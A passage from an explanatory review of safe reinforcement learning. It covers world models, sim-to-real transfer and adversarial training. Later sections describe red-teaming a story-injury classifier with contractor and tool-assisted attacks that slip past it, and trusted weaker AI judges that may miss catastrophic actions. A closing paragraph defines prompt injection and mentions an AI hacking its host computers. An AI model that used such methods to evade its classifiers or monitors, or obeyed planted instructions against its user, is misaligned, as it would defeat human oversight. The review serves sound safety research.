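- Its model may correctly predict a camera image from the bottom of the stairs, but the program that scores images may have learned only from images of corridors. Its score for the stairs could be anything. If it happens to be 0, the entry again stays at 0.

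When the model predicts coordinates, designers can often supply the second ability themselves by writing a rule. Writing a rule that picks out dangerous camera images is much harder, but a person can usually recognise them.

### Asking a person about hypothetical behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let a person judge events that have never happened. Their algorithm, ReQueST, works as follows:

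1. The agent gathers experience without any rewards, for example by moving at random, and the algorithm trains a world model on it.
2. The algorithm uses the model to construct hypothetical trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a set of neural networks, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied.
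4. The agent starts work, choosing actions by planning with the world model and the reward model.

In step 2, the algorithm searches for the trajectory τ (tau) that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the world model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. J measures how useful the person's labels would be, and the algorithm uses four versions of it in turn. The first favours trajectories on which the reward networks disagree. The second favours trajectories with a high predicted reward, which expose mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit. The third favours trajectories with a low predicted reward, which provide examples of danger that are scarce in ordinary experience. The fourth favours trajectories unlike any the person has labelled.

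One experiment used a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner near the goal and had little reason to go near the trap. In the final test, it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with agents whose reward models learned only from labels on real trajectories. Those reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and the agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, although the agent had visited none of them, and the agent never entered the trap.

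This result is weaker than it sounds because the test covered only the second ability. The researchers wrote the agent's movement rule by hand and used a program in place of the person. Each hypothetical trajectory was a single jump from the starting point to any place on the map, even if the agent could not make that jump, so the algorithm could generate a query about the trap without finding a route to it. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

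Reddy and colleagues also tested ReQueST on a car-racing video game, using a learned world model. Of the four kinds of trajectory, those with a low predicted reward helped most, because they showed the car leaving the road. However, the model had learned from random driving, during which the car can also leave the road. They point out that one model can serve many later tasks, so any violations made while training it need not be repeated for each task, and that safe human demonstrations could replace the random driving.

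### Learning from careful people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried this with real people. In their video game, the agent sees a three-dimensional arena from its own viewpoint and collects three apples, one of them behind a gate. The arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. A network learned from their 15,000 trajectories to predict the images that would follow a series of moves. Another contractor spent ten hours watching predicted videos and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing, giving the lowest score whenever it came too close to the edge. The finished agent simulates 128 random series of 100 moves, carries out the first 50 moves of the best one, and then plans again.

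Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard model-free agent, depending on the size of the arena. The falls in its training were all contractors' mistakes. The model-free agent, with a penalty of only 1 point per fall, fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. When the researchers tried penalties of 5 and 10 points, it never learned the task properly. The model-free agent did collect all three apples, whereas the ReQueST agent averaged two.

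Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the contractor's scoring. The new agent was about as safe as the first. So neither the world model nor the reward model needed an example of a fall, presumably because the contractors had often walked near the edge and the agent only had to learn to keep away from it.

Some dangers have no such border. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from a broken cup. They suggest training the model on dropped plastic cups and hoping it generalises.

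A good enough world model would also let designers watch the agent inside it before deployment. This one was not good enough, because apples flickered in and out of existence and long predictions sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for a 15-second episode.

### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent can also build its world model while it works. Thomas and colleagues' method, SMBPO, relies on a human-written rule for what counts as a violation and learns the rest:

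1. The agent runs an episode and stores what happened.
2. Several neural networks, called an ensemble, learn from the stored experience to predict the next state and reward.
3. Starting from stored states, the algorithm simulates ten steps of the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
4. If a simulated step leads to a violation, the policy receives the penalty C from the formula given earlier. It learns from a mixture of 90% simulated and 10% real steps.

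The simulations are short because errors accumulate. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, ten steps in a row are right about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Ten steps are enough only if the agent can still avoid a catastrophe ten steps before it would happen. The robot with the heavy load would need to predict further ahead.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. SMBPO matched or exceeded the rewards of four model-free safety methods "with a fraction of the violations". They plot the violation counts but don't list them. The same method without the penalty caused more violations, so predicting falls was not enough. SMBPO still had some violations, partly because its first data come from random moves, before its networks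 have learned anything. Wendl and colleagues also train in a learned model, but they start from a policy that is already safe.

### Predictions that are too optimistic

A robot that has always avoided the stairs has only seen moves that end on flat floor one square away, so its model may predict that a step into the stairwell will end the same way.

Planning makes such errors more dangerous, even when they are rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. For example, suppose the robot compares many possible routes, 20 of which lead into the stairwell. If the model has a 5% chance of mistaking each of these for a quick way to the desk, and the errors are independent, it will make that mistake about at least one of them about 64% of the time.

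Recent models for robots have this bias. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of world models, including general video generators. They changed successful actions into ones that should fail, for example by making the robot let go of an object too early, and scored how reliably each model predicted the failure. Scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised one model's score for completing ordinary tasks from 14 to 92, but lowered its score for predicting failure from 48.7 to 23.1. A version seven times larger scored only 12.8 for predicting failure, with or without that training.

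*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately five models predict the movement of objects when a robot tries to grasp them. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than that of a trivial method that assumes nothing moves, and two models did worse than this method. Many of these systems produce convincing videos, so a designer could easily trust them too much.

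### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

One remedy is to train several models on the same data from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The agent can then subtract a penalty for disagreement:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − κ × disagreement

If κ (kappa) is 5 and the models disagree by 3 units about what lies behind a door, the agent subtracts 15 points. That is more than a delivery is worth, so the agent leaves the door shut, even if it leads to the goods lift.

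A stricter method plans for the worst prediction in the ensemble. Thomas and colleagues prove that this can guarantee safe actions if the real next state is always among the predicted ones and some available action still looks acceptable in the worst case. In their experiments, they used the average prediction instead because it worked better. They think planning for the worst case was "overly conservative and harmed exploration".

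In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use the model's uncertainty as a proxy for hazards missing from its training data. Their safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous actions, steers the robot away from states where uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In tests with a robot arm, the filter detected potential dangers early and proposed safe actions.

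This only works if the models disagree when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) give a counterexample in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it. All its members had learned the old speed, so they predicted similar wrong positions, and the car hit an obstacle. Similarly, five models trained in the corridor might all predict flat floor in the stairwell.

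Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When the error grows, the filter checks a wider range of possible states and scores the next action by the worst of them. In the slippery zone, it steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they altered the timing of the model or its camera images, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classed many states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks.

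Their filter responds only after it detects an error, so it doesn't help if the first wrong prediction is fatal. Its statistical guarantee is also loose. With the settings for the vase task, the real error could exceed the assumed range on about 30% of the steps in a long run without violating the guarantee. A 2026 survey, *World Models*, concludes that reliably estimating uncertainty over long predictions remains "largely unsolved", and that models are most vulnerable on rare events.

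### Teaching the model about failure

The more direct remedy is to train the model on failures. Zhao and colleagues varied the position, angle and timing of successful grasps in a conventional simulator and recorded about 62,000 attempts. Training on part of this data, with extra attention to the objects and points of contact, cut one model's error by 28%. Error fell less on clips related to failure (21%) than on the others (37%).

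Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, also altered successful actions, then carried them out in a simulator or on a real robot to see which ones failed. Before this training, their model predicted success for about 80% of 484 failed actions held out for testing. Afterwards, it did so for 30% to 43% across four training runs. On a real arm that picked up cups, the figure fell from 90% to 33%, though this test included only 30 failures.

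The model also wrongly predicted failure for more of the actions that succeeded, 38% compared with 31% before. A model that always predicted failure would never mistake a failure for a success, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often the model rated a random success above a random failure. Guessing would score 50%. The score rose from about 50% to 74% on the type of task for which the model had seen failures. Among three other types, it rose from 52% to 63% on one and from 47% to 59% on another, and stayed at about 49% on the last.

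Those last three results matter most for catastrophes. To collect examples of failures, researchers can drop cups repeatedly, but they can't push a robot down the stairs onto a person. They would have to hope that a model trained on harmless failures also predicts catastrophic ones, and so far this kind of transfer is weak.

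## Simulated catastrophes and their transfer to the real world

An engineer can write a simulator in which a robot falls down stairs onto people thousands of times without hurting anyone. Each simulated fall triggers the penalty and changes the robot's estimates as a real fall would. The simulator calculates each step from equations the engineer wrote, so it can predict a fall even if no robot has ever fallen, whereas a learned world model has to extrapolate from recorded experience.

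For the delivery robot, the engineer has to supply three things:

- The physics includes the robot's mass, the grip of its wheels, the strength of its brakes and the delay in its sensors.
- The scenarios set the layout of the floor, the loads the robot carries and where people walk.
- The penalty rule picks out the falls. This is the easy part, because the simulator holds the exact position of every object.

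The resulting policy has crashed many times in simulation without hurting anyone. Training is also fast. In *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), 200 million steps of training took under an hour on a single graphics card. A real robot taking 60 steps per second would need about 39 days without a break to take as many.

The policy can still fail in the real building, for two reasons. One is the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the world does. Suppose the engineer assumed a dry floor, on which the robot stops from 2 metres per second in 0.34 metres. The robot learns to brake half a metre from the stairs. On a wet floor with a third of the grip, it needs 1.02 metres to stop, so it goes over the edge.

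The other reason is that the simulator never contained the danger. Perhaps a second stairwell lies behind a fire door that the engineer modelled as always closed. When somebody props the door open, the robot has never fallen down those stairs in simulation, so the penalty has not taught it to avoid them. More training steps would not help, nor would a better estimate of the floor's grip.

### Training on a model that is slightly wrong

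In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) measured how much a rough simulator helps on four control problems: regulating a patient's blood sugar with insulin, a harder version with two hormones, running a chemical reactor, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each problem had an "actual" environment and an estimated model of it with some of the numbers wrong. The actual environments were also simulations, so nobody was at risk and the researchers knew exactly how much each model differed from its actual environment.

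An episode ended in failure when the system left its safe range, and the agent lost 10,000 or 100,000 points, depending on the problem. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 episodes in the real environment, before any model-free method had trained on the estimated model.

| Method | Uses the estimated model? | Blood sugar, insulin only | Blood sugar, two hormones | Reactor | Pole on a cart |
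|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard model-free algorithm | No | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| CPO, which learns to respect a safety limit | No | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SEditor, which learns to correct unsafe actions | No | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| RPL, which learns adjustments to a planning controller | Yes | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| The planning controller alone, which never learns | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
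| RL-AR, the proposed method | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three methods could learn only by failing, and in the reactor a hundred episodes were not enough. Even the two designed for safety learn their limits from violations.

Tian and colleagues then pretrained these three methods on the estimated model. This reduced their failures in the actual environment, but of the twelve combinations of method and problem, only SEditor on the simpler blood-sugar problem stopped failing. They conclude that this kind of pretraining "is not an effective approach to achieve safety".

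Some of the errors in the estimated models were small. The reactor model had only two wrong numbers, one off by 5% and the other by 10%. On the cart, the real pole was three times as heavy as the estimated one. The sim-to-real gap may not explain every failure, because the pretrained agents kept exploring and learning after the transfer, and a frozen policy might have failed less often.

RL-AR instead blends the learner's action with the action of a controller that plans ahead on the estimated model and rules out any plan predicted to leave the safe range. At first the controller has at least 99.9% of the weight, and the learner gains influence in a given state only as its own estimates there improve.

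This protection also depends on the model. Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of the simulated patient to represent new patients whose bodies responded differently. RL-AR had no failures until both parameters were at or below three-eighths of their estimated values. All the failures came from the controller, which was planning with estimates that no longer matched the patient. That margin is generous, but a doctor would not know in advance whether a real patient fell within it.

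### Randomising the simulator

An engineer who doesn't know how slippery the floor will be can train the robot on many simulated floors. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical parameters for each run, such as a grip between 0.2 and 0.8, a load between 0 and 20 kilograms and a sensor delay between 10 and 50 milliseconds. The robot learns one policy that has to work across all these conditions. Roboticists use this method widely because it needs no change to the learning algorithm and simulators can run thousands of variants in parallel.

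Its weakness for safety is that it usually optimises an average. Suppose the designer allows an average of at most 0.1 falls per trip, and a policy falls once on every trip on the slipperiest tenth of the simulated floors but never on the others. Its average is 0.1, so it passes. If the real floor is that slippery, the robot will fall on every trip.

Besides the problem of averaging, domain randomisation can fail even when every simulator is almost exactly right. In an example from As and colleagues, the agent chooses once between two actions, and either may lead to a state that is both rewarding and costly. In the simulators, the first action leads there 51% of the time and the second 50%. In reality the figures are 52% and 51%. The budget allows 51%. The agent picks the first action, because it earns more and just meets the budget in simulation, and then exceeds the budget in reality. This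 can happen however small the simulators' error is, because an agent that maximises reward tends to use up the whole budget in simulation.

Drawing from a wider range does not reliably fix this. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of one throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the resulting policies still broke the safety limit.

### Planning for a bounded gap

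A more cautious engineer puts a limit on how wrong the simulator can be and trains a policy that is safe anywhere within it. Wendl and colleagues express this as a set of plausible worlds. If μ(s,a) is the next state that the simulator predicts, the set contains every f for which

|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ u(s,a)

Here u(s,a) is the largest error the engineer considers possible for that state and action. If the simulated robot stops in 0.34 metres and the engineer thinks this could be wrong by up to 0.7 metres, the robot must brake at least 1.04 metres from the stairs, which is just enough for the wet floor. The guarantee holds only if the real error is never larger than u. If the engineer thought a fire door was always closed, the set doesn't include the possibility that it is open.

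As and colleagues work out how much a given error can matter. They define a cost for unsafe events and show that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × D

- D is the average distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality, over the situations that the policy meets in simulation.
- L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.
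- γ is the discount factor, as before.

With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. It is this large because a small error at each step can build up over a long run. If L is 1 and D is only 0.01, the real cost could be 0.99 higher than the simulated one. When each violation costs 1, a policy with no violations in simulation could have a discounted total of almost one violation in reality.

Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system. SPiDR, which stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", estimates the danger from disagreement among simulators instead:

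1. The simulator draws a set of physical parameters and carries out one step of the current policy.
2. It repeats the same action from the same state with several other sets of parameters.
3. The algorithm measures how much the predicted next states vary, multiplies this by a constant λ, and adds the result to the cost of the step.
4. A standard algorithm trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost within the budget.

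For the delivery robot, the simulators would make similar predictions about a slow move in the middle of the corridor and different predictions about hard braking near the stairs. The robot would receive an extra penalty for the hard braking, even on runs in which it stopped in time. In three simulated tasks, eight sets of parameters were enough to keep the policy within budget.

SPiDR comes with a proof that the policy will respect the budget in reality if the added cost is large enough to cover the real gap. Showing that disagreement between simulators can stand in for that gap requires assuming that reality is close to the range of simulators. If every simulator leaves out the same danger, their disagreement won't reveal it, as with the ensembles of learned models.

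SPiDR did work despite one omission of this kind. As and colleagues trained a race-car policy in a simulator that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it in one that included them. Of the four methods compared, only SPiDR stayed within the budget. This is probably because the simulators' predictions already differed most for fast, aggressive driving, which is also where tyre forces matter most.

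### Tests on real robots

As and colleagues then trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on two machines. A fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving the arena, and harder collisions incurred higher costs. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow steering commands. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which any joint entered the outer part of its range, because extreme movements can make the legs collide and the robot fall. The team ran each car policy five times and each robot policy ten times.

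| | In simulation | On the real car | On the real Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Within budget | Far over budget | Far over budget |
| SPiDR | Within budget | Within budget | Within budget |

The middle step is the most useful part of this result because an engineer who checked the domain-randomised policies only in simulation would have approved them.

The extra caution reduced reward little, if at all. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more because the domain-randomised policies drove too fast and overshot the goal. SPiDR completed all its Go1 trials without a fall, whereas RAMU, an earlier method for handling uncertain physics, completed 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. That comparison somewhat favours SPiDR, since RAMU had trained with only one set of physical parameters.

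A simpler kind of caution did not work on the car. In this test, As and colleagues trained a domain-randomised policy with a cost budget of zero, hoping to keep the real cost below the true budget, but the real cost still exceeded it. The learning algorithm had difficulty reaching zero cost even in simulation, and a stricter budget applies equally everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

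These tests fall short of the "never once" standard. The budgets were above zero, so "safe" meant few violations. A joint near the end of its range is also not a catastrophe. There were also far too few trials to detect a fall that happens once in several hundred runs.

λ is also difficult to choose. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real system with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, but the engineer has to judge what is large enough from experience of the simulator's accuracy. If the failure would be a real catastrophe, the engineer could not lower λ until something went wrong and then raise it again.

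Once a robot is running, real data can rule out some of the worlds that seemed plausible before. Wendl and colleagues started a similar real car with a cautious policy from a simulator and let it keep learning on the track. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled its reward and stayed within its safety budget throughout.

### Making rare crashes common

Catastrophes are as rare in a faithful simulator as they are in the real world. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and a driverless car passing at normal speed hits the pedestrian in 5% of those cases. The car then crashes once in two million simulated trips, and it learns nothing about the crash from most of them.

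The engineer can make the pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips instead. The car now gets plenty of practice, but the simulator gives a false picture of how dangerous the road is. Importance weighting corrects this. Each simulated trip counts in proportion to

weight = probability in the real world / probability in the simulator

For trips with a pedestrian, the weight is 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. For trips without one, it is 0.99999/0.5, or almost exactly 2.

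Suppose the engineer runs 10,000 trips, 5,000 of them with a pedestrian, and the car crashes in 250. Weighting each crash by 0.00002 gives the correct crash rate of 250 × 0.00002/10,000, or one in two million, whereas the unweighted rate would be 2.5%. Without oversampling, the engineer would have to simulate about 500 million trips, 50,000 times as many, to see 250 crashes and get an equally precise answer.

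The weights matter for training too. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000,000 points and the reward for a trip is 10. In the real world, the average penalty for passing the van at normal speed is 0.00001 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 0.5 points. In the oversampled simulator, it is 25,000 points, so a car trained there without weights might refuse to pass parked vans. With weights, each simulated crash deducts 20 points, and crashes happen on one trip in 40, so the average is again 0.5. These smaller, more frequent deductions also solve the problem with rare penalties described earlier, where most training runs had no deduction and a few had one that was far too large.

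The car can learn emergency braking from unweighted trips, because once the pedestrian is in view, the best time to brake doesn't depend on how often pedestrians appear. Only earlier decisions, such as how fast to pass a van, depend on the true frequency. Designers who hold to the "never once" standard may prefer to keep the frequency somewhat exaggerated and accept a slower car.

Oversampling, like the simulator itself, depends on the engineer to think of the pedestrian, estimate how often one steps out, and make the simulated pedestrian move like a real person. If the engineer estimates that pedestrians step out on one trip in 100,000 and the true rate is one in 10,000, the calculated crash rate is ten times too low. Weighting also can't account for an event that the simulator never produces, because there are no samples to weight.

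### Evidence from driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide far more real-world evidence than a toy race car. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, develops its driving software both in simulation and on real roads. In September 2026 it compared its cars with human drivers over 271 million miles with no one at the wheel. The company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply roughly 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the difference was even larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

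The figures are Waymo's own, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

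This is good evidence that software developed partly in simulation can drive more safely than people do on the roads where Waymo operates. It does not show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo also relies on real driving, detailed maps and test drivers, and nobody has compared its cars with a version trained without a simulator. Because the results vary between cities, the same advantage may not carry over to a new kind of road.

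Even 271 million miles may be too few to include the rarest accidents. If a type of disaster happened on average once every 100 million miles, there would still be a 7% chance that Waymo had encountered none.

Waymo's driverless cars showed a more specific weakness on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones and one had tried to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, its second such halt of the year. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations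 of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, none of them would appear in a count of injury crashes. A fleet can therefore have a low rate of injury crashes and still repeatedly make the same dangerous mistake in one uncommon situation. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed may meet workers on foot, so the absence of injuries is partly luck.

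The incidents are weaker evidence about why the cars failed. Construction zones are a familiar hazard, so Waymo's engineers very likely simulated them. The simulated cones and barriers may have looked too much alike, the cars may have misread the real ones, or the software may have handled most closures correctly and failed on a few unusual layouts. Only the first explanation would clearly be a failure of transfer from simulation.

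Waymo is still testing with trained specialists on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A specialist who can take the wheel is a blocker in the sense used earlier, so the cars can encounter real construction zones again with someone there to stop them.

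## Searching for catastrophes with an adversary

The engineer who wrote the delivery robot's simulator modelled the fire door as always closed, so the robot never practised with it open. Adversarial training uses a second program, called the adversary, to look for cases like this one. The adversary chooses the grip of the floor, the load, the positions of the doors and the movements of people, and it scores a point whenever the robot falls down the stairs. Every fall it finds goes into the robot's training data, along with the penalty.

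### A game between the agent and its environment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a general model of the problem in 2016. In this model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, the full record of what the agent observed and did. During training, a judge (Christiano calls it an oracle) can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic, including a made-up one. Training can therefore begin before the agent has taken any real actions.

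In a real episode the agent can't consult the judge, because nobody has time to review each action. If a real episode ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the agent has failed, however much reward it collected before. Christiano measures an agent by its probability of failing and by its total reward if it doesn't fail. He assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The agent should earn as much reward as the best such policy.

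With unlimited access to the judge, a simple procedure works. Before every real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the judge the transcripts.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, and go back to step 1.
3. If none of them is, let the agent act in the real world.

The loop ends because a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. Some policy never earns a −1, so each −1 moves the agent towards policies that avoid it. Step 2 happens at most as many times as the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. The agent still learns what to avoid by incurring the penalty, but all the catastrophes are imaginary.

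Step 1 is the obstacle. If the robot can receive ten different observations at each of 30 time steps, there are 10^30 possible sequences to check. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years, and each extra time step would multiply that by ten.

Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a game. The adversary plays the environment and chooses what the agent observes, and the agent chooses its actions. If the judge calls the resulting transcript catastrophic, the adversary receives +1, the agent receives −1, and both learn from the result. Otherwise the adversary receives −1. The agent may act in the real world once it has played N games in a row without a catastrophic transcript.

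A run of N games without a catastrophe can miss rare failures. A larger N makes this less likely, but even if no catastrophe occurs, the result applies only to the adversary that played.

### When the game can fail

The judge has to recognise the catastrophe, but a powerful AI system might propose something disastrous that looks harmless to a person. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler calls the difficulty of judging a system's actions one of two main reasons alignment is hard. Christiano proposes a judge made up of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the agent.

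*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, considers using a weaker but trusted AI system as the judge. This judge could take more time than the stronger system, question it, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. It would be useful even if it had only a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action. But if it has no chance of recognising a catastrophic action, no amount of searching will reveal that action. An overcautious judge may also flag so many harmless actions that a dangerous system no longer stands out.

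The adversary also has to be able to produce the catastrophe. For example, it can't prop open a fire door that doesn't open in the simulator. A language model is easier to attack in this respect, since its input is text and the adversary can write anything a user could write. However, there is far too much possible text to try all of it. Christiano gives the example of a search that needs 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A day of searching would find 16 failures and a year would find 24. Thousands of robots working in real buildings could easily run into the 25th failure.

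Finally, the agent has to be able to avoid the catastrophe. Suppose the adversary can make the floor collapse under the robot, and the judge looks only at the outcome. Then every policy leads to a catastrophic transcript in some environment, and the training loop never ends. The designer could forbid such moves, but would need to know what could happen in the real world. Alternatively, the judge could assess the robot's decision instead of the outcome. Christiano defines a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision after observations that it should have been able to handle. The collapsing floor then doesn't count as a catastrophe, but the judge's task is harder because it has to decide what the robot could reasonably have known.

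### Finding rare falls in simulation

An adversary needs examples of failure to learn from, and there are few when the agent hardly ever fails. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues got these examples for a simulated humanoid from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often. They trained a network on those falls to predict the chance of failure from any starting position. The adversary drew many starting positions at random, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

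They ran the same test on a simulated driving agent, counting any collision with a wall as a failure. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents in each setting.

| Setting | Random testing | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the median agent, the adversary needed 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Finding one fall of the humanoid took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

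Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting positions from which the agent had failed during training. This usually worked better than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others. Adversarial training carries the same risk, since an agent can learn the adversary's examples without learning what they have in common.

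The predictor can also improve estimates of the failure rate, if each failure is weighted as in the driving simulator with too many pedestrians. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 510,000 episodes with random testing and 15,000 with the weighted method. Better estimates help a designer choose between agents. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in random testing and so could not be ranked. The weighted method chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

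The method relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same ways as its predecessors. A new kind of failure would not appear in the training history, so the predictor would send the adversary to the wrong places. Like training with penalties, the method depends on violations, although these were simulated. It makes good use of past falls, but it would have nothing to learn from if the agent had never fallen in training.

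### Stories without injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training on a language task that Christiano had suggested. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A classifier rejected sentences that it judged to break this rule, so a "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

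The choice of task was sensible. A person can usually recognise an injury, but nobody can write a rule that covers every way of describing one. After training the classifier on ordinary stories, the researchers attacked it in three rounds and added the results to its training data:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still got through.
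- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

They then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

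The attacks took about twice as long, an improvement well outside the margin of error. The contractors' later examples also tended to be milder, with more injuries that were only implied. The strict filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers liked the sentences it accepted almost as much as unfiltered ones.

Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is still far from a guarantee. A hundred contractors who each need 26 minutes per failure would find about 230 an hour, down from about 460. Making the search a million times slower would take 20 doublings, and the first was probably the easiest. The time per failure also depends on who is looking. The researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did, because they searched differently.

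Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 passages, 2,447 were injurious, and the classifier missed two of these before the training and two after it. Two misses are too few to show whether the true miss rate had halved or stayed the same, and a much larger test would have been expensive because people had to label every passage.

The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one member produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the 0.18% threshold for rejection. The classifier had also barely learned from the tool-assisted examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classed more than 99% of a held-out set as harmless, though most contained injuries. It may simply have become more likely to reject text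 that resembled the contractors' work.

They thought that the training had included too few of the worst failures and that they should have retrained the classifier much more often, so that contractors couldn't keep reusing the same trick. They also wanted a different kind of task, because this classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. The catastrophes that worry them most, such as an AI system hacking the computers it runs on, require skill, and a system with that much skill might also learn more easily to avoid causing them.

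### Automated attackers

Contractors are slow, and a model can quickly learn their habits. Newer work also trains the adversary, which brings it much closer to Christiano's game. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user.

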